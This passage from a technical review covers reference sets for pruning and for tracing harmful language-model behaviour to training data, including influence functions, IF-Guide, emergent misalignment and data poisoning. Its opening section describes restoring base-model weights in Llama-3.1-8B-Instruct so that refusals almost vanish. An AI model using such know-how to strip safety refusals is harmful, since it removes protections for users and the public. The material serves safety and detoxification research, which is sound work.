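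$$w_i = w_i^{\text{chat}} + \alpha_i\,(w_i^{\text{base}} - w_i^{\text{chat}})$$

A mask value of 0 leaves the chat model's row as it is, and a value of 1 restores the row from the base model. At each training step, the method picks a random number of rows to restore and gives the highest-scoring rows the largest mask values. The mixed model then answers a set of harmful requests several times, and a judge rates how helpful the answers are. The method adjusts the scores to favour rows whose restoration leads to higher ratings. Varying the number of rows produces a single ranking that works for both small and large changes.

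Restoring the top 1% of weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost eliminated refusals:

| Measure | Original chat model | 1% restored, learned scores | 1% restored, gradient scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness on StrongREJECT | 2.6 | 84.0 | 59.5 |
| Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | 27.1% | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Maths problems | 81.0% | 79.5% | 76.5% |
| Following instructions | 74.7% | 71.7% | 47.5% |
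| MMLU | 69.1% | 69.5% | 67.8% |

The gradient scores come from a variant of integrated gradients with the same training objective. The rows selected with these scores affect refusal, but using them damaged instruction following far more than using the rows selected with learned scores. Learning the scores therefore improved the selection with the same prompts.

The method has no general set. It preserved other abilities partly because the judge rewards useful answers, so a model that could no longer write or follow instructions would get low ratings. That protection would disappear if the aim were to remove harmful answers, because a judge that rewards harmlessness would give its highest rating to a refusal or a string of nonsense. Training would then need a second reward for good answers to ordinary requests, and the engineer would have to choose those requests as carefully as the examples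 in any other general set.

Restoring a row of weights from the base model is a milder change than setting it to zero, because the base model's row is still useful. But restoring requires another version of the model without the unwanted behaviour, which engineers often lack. Base models usually answer harmful requests too, so restoring their weights would not remove that ability.

### Comparing features instead of weights

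A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Many features respond to one recognisable subject or style. An engineer can run harmful and harmless texts through the model, compare how strongly each feature responds to the two sets, and suppress the features that respond mainly to the harmful texts.

This could help where insults and sarcasm share neurons but have separate features. But the choice of texts matters as much as it does for weights, because the comparison will also pick out features that represent any difference in format between the two collections.

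Eswar and colleagues report that existing studies have compared ways of choosing features linked to refusal, such as the difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts. They excluded such methods from their own comparison because suppressing a feature usually means changing activations while the model runs, whereas pruning leaves an ordinary model with some weights set to zero. The autoencoder that supplies the features also reproduces the activations only approximately. When Arora and colleagues scored features to find circuits, they had to treat the remaining error as a component with its own score. Suppressing a harmful feature may therefore leave part of the behaviour in that error.

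### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it controls for | Data needed | Main evidence | Use in pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Form, length and most wording, but often not subject | Harmful prompts with harmless twins, plus general text | More refusals, but many false ones (Eswar and colleagues) | Tested for adding refusals |
| Near neighbours | Subjects and wording close to the behaviour | Harmless examples at several distances from the target | Less damage to related knowledge (Peleg and colleagues) | Borrowed from unlearning |
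| Thresholds and clusters | Strength and variety of the behaviour | A large pool of responses and a classifier | Fewer unsafe answers, some loss of utility (Si and colleagues) | Designed for pruning |
| Outlier removal or supporting facts | Spread or coverage of the target set | A measure of similarity, or links between facts | Better forgetting with supporting facts, at a cost to nearby knowledge (*Making LLMs Truly Forget*) | Borrowed from unlearning |
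| Learned scores | Effects of changing many components together | Prompts, a judge and a second version of the model | Refusals removed with little other damage (Arora and colleagues) | Tested by restoring weights, not zeroing them |
| Feature contrast | Whatever the two collections have in common | Two collections of text and a sparse autoencoder | Studies of refusal features | Usually changes activations instead |

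None of these experiments used matched pairs to prune the ability to write harmful answers. This would require pairs of answers as well as pairs of requests, all written by the same model so that its habits of phrasing cancel out. The engineer could score the answers as Orgad and colleagues did, use the harmless twins to find the components specific to harm, and use a separate general set with near neighbours to protect the rest. To measure how much the twins and the near neighbours each contribute, the engineer could repeat the removal once with ordinary instructions in place of the twins and once without the near neighbours.

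## Reference sets for tracing harmful behaviour to training data

Attribution can also score training examples instead of weights. For example, a developer can estimate how much each training document contributed to the model's insults, remove the highest-scoring documents and retrain the model. These scores also depend on a reference set that shows the behaviour, and researchers have had much the same trouble with it as in pruning. Papers in this field call the reference examples "queries".

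### Influence functions

Most of these methods build on influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the standard derivation. Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on a training example $z$. Training on $n$ examples looks for the weights that minimise the average loss. If example $z$ counts for an extra amount $\varepsilon$, the best weights become

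$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta)$$

At a minimum, the gradient is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, shows how the weights move:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Now let $\phi$ measure the behaviour, for instance as the log-probability of a toxic text. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on the behaviour is

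$$I(z) = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

A positive value means that more training on $z$ would make the behaviour more likely. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a language model, so the only reliable way to test the scores is to remove the examples and retrain the model.

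The reference set enters through $\nabla\phi$. One toxic sentence can't represent toxicity in general, so researchers average the gradient over $K$ queries, each a prompt $p_k$ with a completion $c_k$:

$$\nabla\phi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla\log p(c_k \mid p_k)$$

The SNIP score and influence functions both use this average gradient over the queries. SNIP multiplies each entry by the corresponding model weight to get the signed target score used in pruning, while influence functions compare the whole vector with the gradient of a training example. Anything the queries share besides the behaviour therefore contaminates both kinds of score.

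Suppose a model has two weights, one for grammar and one for insults, and the toxic queries have an average gradient of (3, 1). The loss curves ten times as sharply along the grammar weight, because every training text constrains it. An ordinary sentence pushes the weights in the direction (3, 0) and an insult in the direction (1, 2). Without the Hessian, the ordinary sentence scores 9 and the insult 5. Using the Hessian divides the grammar part by ten, which changes the scores to 0.9 and 2.3, so the insult ranks first. But a document's score is a sum over its tokens, so even with the Hessian, a harmless document with ten ordinary sentences would score 9, more than the insult's 2.3.

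### Toxic queries alone

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first had the model generate its own queries, but its completions were toxic too rarely and in too few ways. They switched to RealToxicityPrompts, which also supplied the toxic prompts for OPT, and kept the prompt-completion pairs whose completions the Detoxify classifier rated as toxic.

They trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights, on a billion tokens of web text and scored every training document against the toxic queries. They then retrained the model from scratch without the top-scoring documents. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but worsened perplexity by 21% and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 13%. They do not report removing half the documents at random, so part of that damage may come from having less text.

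High-scoring documents often contained many common tokens unrelated to toxicity, such as punctuation or the word "the", again because of the shared part of the score.

### Adding non-toxic queries

Coalson and colleagues therefore added non-toxic queries from the same collection and subtracted their average gradient:

$$\Delta I(z) = -(\nabla\phi_{\text{toxic}} - \nabla\phi_{\text{safe}})^{\top} H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

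If the non-toxic queries in the two-weight example have an average gradient of (3, 0), the difference is (0, 1). The ordinary sentences then score 0, however many there are, and the insult scores 2. This is the same rule as subtraction on model components. It adds almost no computation, because the developer subtracts the two averages once, before scoring any training text.

The method, IF-Guide, also scores individual tokens, because one abusive sentence would barely affect the overall score of a long, mostly harmless document. Even with the subtraction, selecting the highest-scoring tokens worked poorly in early tests. The team therefore ranked documents by how many of their tokens scored in the top 1% and by the sum of those scores. They went down this list, selecting each high-scoring token and one neighbour on either side, until they had 2% of all tokens.

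Finally, they penalised the selected tokens instead of deleting them. Let $T$ be the set of selected tokens in a document. The training loss becomes

$$-\sum_{j \notin T}\log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \lambda\sum_{j \in T}\log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

The first sum is the usual loss. The second rises when the model assigns a selected token a high probability, so the model learns to avoid it. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 would ignore the selected tokens without penalising them. The team set it to 1.

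The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic. "Filtered" means that the team ran Detoxify on the training texts and replaced every text it flagged with clean text. The last column shows accuracy at predicting the final word of a passage.

| Model | Ordinary training | Filtered | IF-Guide | Perplexity, ordinary → IF-Guide | Final-word accuracy, ordinary → IF-Guide |
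|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56.0% | 30.4% | 5.4% | 25.8 → 26.8 | 45.0% → 43.3% |
| Pythia-410M | 57.5% | 33.4% | 8.5% | 20.8 → 21.9 | 47.6% → 46.2% |
| Pythia-1B | 59.1% | 35.7% | 6.5% | 18.7 → 22.2 | 50.9% → 46.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.3% | 35.0% | 8.5% | 17.8 → 23.0 | 50.7% → 44.5% |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than filtering did, but it clearly worsened perplexity in the two larger models, which the paper attributes to the small amount of training text. Fine-tuning pretrained models with the same loss cut the share of prompts with a toxic completion by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, while raising perplexity by at most 0.5%.

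How much of the success comes from the non-toxic queries is unknown, because Coalson and colleagues never removed them while keeping everything else the same. They did vary the number of selected tokens, the number of neighbours, the score threshold, the penalty and the number of queries. For Pythia-410M, ignoring the selected tokens left 26% of prompts with a toxic completion, while penalising them left 9%. The number of neighbours mattered just as much. With no neighbours, 43% of prompts had a toxic completion, compared with 9% with one on each side and 45% with two. Because the results are so sensitive to this setting, the method will need careful tuning on any new behaviour.

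The full reference set had about 20,000 toxic and 64,000 non-toxic queries. A set of 10,000, half of each kind, worked nearly as well, but with 1,000, 19% of prompts had a toxic completion. Pruning studies have used far fewer examples, perhaps because the answers to a few hundred harmful requests take fewer forms than toxicity in a billion tokens of web text.

Detoxify both labelled the queries and judged the completions, much as the Perspective API did in the OPT experiments. The improvement was smaller when measured with a second classifier, built to detect subtler hostility. For Pythia-1B, the share of prompts with a toxic completion fell from 56% to 23% with this classifier, and from 59% to 6.5% with Detoxify.

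One of Coalson and colleagues' experiments suggests that their IF-Guide model learned to represent toxic text well enough to suppress it, although they conclude that their models avoid toxic concepts entirely. They computed the direction that separates the model's activations on toxic and non-toxic prompts, and pushed the activations the opposite way. The model then produced toxic text for practically every prompt.

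### An altered copy as the contrast

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used a contrast that needs only one example of the fault. The researchers studied data poisoning, in which an attacker slips altered images into the training data so that the model misclassifies certain pictures. They took one misclassified picture and computed the influence of every training image on it. They then gave the picture a random label and blurred, rotated or recoloured it, and computed the influences again.

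The influence of the poisoned images fell consistently, while that of clean images showed no clear trend. Because a single alteration is a weak test, the researchers flagged a training image only if its influence fell sharply under nearly all the alterations. The altered copy serves as the harmless member of a matched pair, since it keeps most of the picture but breaks its link to the attack. The experiments used the image classifier ResNet-18 on small images from the CIFAR datasets, with 125 to 500 poisoned images among 50,000. They did not test language models, for which it is harder to make alterations because a text's subject and form must stay the same.

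### Tracing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated questions. It provides a cleaner test because researchers know which data caused it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education to find out whether some examples did more harm than others.

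Their queries are the fine-tuned model's own answers, the kind that failed for Coalson and colleagues. Here the model misbehaves often enough, with over 40% of answers misaligned. The team sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, and another model rated each answer's alignment from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the question's average rating $\bar{s}$ from the rating $s_i$ of each answer $c_i$ and used the result as a weight:

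$$\nabla\phi = -\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})\,\nabla\log p(c_i \mid q)$$

If four answers to a question score 9, 9, 1 and 1, the average is 5, and the numbers in brackets are 4, 4, −4 and −4. These numbers always add up to zero for each question, so whatever all the answers have in common, such as being in English or giving advice, cancels out. What remains is the difference between aligned and misaligned answers to the same question. A developer doesn't need a separate harmless set, because the model produces both kinds of answer.

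After training on all the career examples, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this. Removing the 20% with the highest influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. Each result is an average over 12 training runs. Choosing queries from only half of the questions worked as well as using all of them, so the effect was not just overfitting to the test questions.

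The influential examples differ between models. For advice on cars, scores from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, but for careers and education the correlation was sometimes negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. But Coalson and colleagues could select toxic tokens with one model and use them to train another with little loss of effectiveness. Slurs are probably toxic to any model, while how much a given piece of bad career advice shifts a model's general conduct may depend on what the model learned before.

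Kowal and colleagues tried another way of keeping irrelevant features out of the queries. One of theirs was an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced it to training examples about legal terms and tax relief. The team therefore replaced the probability of the answer with its activation along a direction $v$ inside the model that represents the trait, such as "evil":

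$$\phi = v^{\top} a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the model's activation on query $x$. The highest-scoring examples were then about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing examples by these scores worked better than with ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The choice of texts has not gone away, though, because a direction for "evil" usually comes from comparing activations on texts with and without the trait.

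The queries were the fine-tuned model's own answers with the highest trait ratings. Using the top five instead of only the top one made little difference, whereas IF-Guide needed thousands. Half of the examples in these datasets are bad in much the same way, so a single query may be enough to find them.

### Queries from before and after training

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a harmful behaviour that nobody had introduced on purpose. Preference training made OLMo 2 7B comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. For example, the model refused when asked to spread false information about a competitor, but it usually complied when the same request ended with "no more than 50 words".

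To isolate this fault, they generated 8,000 harmful requests and tested each with and without a formatting instruction, on the model before and after preference training. They kept only the 150 requests for which the trained model gave a toxic answer with the instruction and the answers in the other three conditions were harmless. This selection holds the subject and wording of each request constant and excludes requests the model would have answered anyway.

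For each of the 150, they subtracted the average activations on the old answer from those on the new one, then averaged these differences. Each training example pairs a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, so they computed a similar difference for each example and ranked the examples by how closely its direction matched that of the average difference.

Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 examples lowered the rate of harmful answers by 63%, with no noticeable loss in maths or instruction following. Many of these examples had a preferred answer that complied and a rejected one that refused. Swapping the two answers instead of deleting the example lowered the rate by 78% but made the model slightly worse at maths. A gradient-based method using the same 150 requests did less well at 30,000 examples but better when removing the fewest, so even with a good reference set, the best scoring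 method depends on how many examples are removed.

Both changes also made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. The contrast compares complying with refusing, so it probably also captures some willingness to answer sensitive but legitimate questions, as in the pruned models.

### Safe examples that look unsafe

Refusals cause particular trouble when the reference set contains only harmful examples. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for data attribution, places fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and measures how well each method finds them. In a harder version, the ordinary data also include safe answers to toxic prompts. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The attribution scores come from Llama-3.2-1B, and the last two rows show results for safety classifiers.

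| Method | Ordinary conversations only | With safe answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods wrongly flagged many refusals as unsafe, because a refusal shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with the request it answers. A developer who deleted them would lose the examples that teach the model to be safe. The queries included no refusals to subtract, so the benchmark does not show how much a contrast like IF-Guide's would help.

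In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that a model's long harmful answers make poor queries, because most of their tokens are harmless and dilute the signal. For jailbreaks, they used a classifier to pick fewer than 200 suspicious examples from more than 40,000 in the training data, checked them by hand, and used the confirmed ones as queries to find the rest of the harmful examples. For gender bias, where the model's answers are short, those answers worked well enough as queries.

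### When other examples teach the same behaviour

Even with good queries, removing the top-scoring data may not remove the behaviour. An Alignment Forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove ordinary chatbot habits from an OLMo model, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling". Yet removing the top-ranked 10% of documents did not make the phrase less common, whichever attribution method ranked them. For most of the habits, no method did better than removing documents at random.

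The methods did work on a mixture of harmless data and data that causes emergent misalignment, so they were not simply broken. But the habits also appeared in models trained only on coding problems. Such training may bring out habits the model had already learned in earlier stages, in which case a small group of documents would not be responsible for them.

Paulo and colleagues found that their bad-advice examples were similarly redundant. Training on a random 5% of them made the model about as misaligned as training on all of them, which explains why removing the most influential fifth lowered misalignment by only five points.

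### What carries over to pruning

The contrast carries over directly, because influence functions and SNIP scores start from the same average gradient. An engineer could, for example, use the weighting of Paulo and colleagues to score a weight $w$. Let $h_i$ be the harmfulness of the model's answer $c_i$ to a request $q$, and $\bar{h}$ the average over its answers to that request:

$$T_w = w\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})\,\frac{\partial \log p(c_i \mid q)}{\partial w}$$

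All the answers come from the same model and respond to the same request. The pruning experiments on harmful answers lacked this control. The score needs requests that the model answers sometimes harmfully and sometimes harmlessly, because the sum is zero if the model always refuses. The score would still need a general reference set.

Wrongly removing something does less harm when filtering data than when pruning weights. If a developer wrongly deletes an article about gardening, the model can learn the same grammar and most of the same facts from other articles during retraining. Pruning is not followed by further training that could repair the loss. Xiao and Aranguri deleted 8% of their training examples without a noticeable loss in maths, whereas the pruning that made LLaMA-3.1-8B refuse more hateful and criminal requests badly damaged its maths. The general set therefore has to be more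 complete for pruning than for filtering data.

The behaviour can also return during retraining, because the model can learn it from any harmful examples that the scores missed. This can't happen to a pruned model unless someone trains it further. Weak results from filtering data are therefore poor evidence that the same queries would fail in pruning, and an engineer would have to test them separately for that use.
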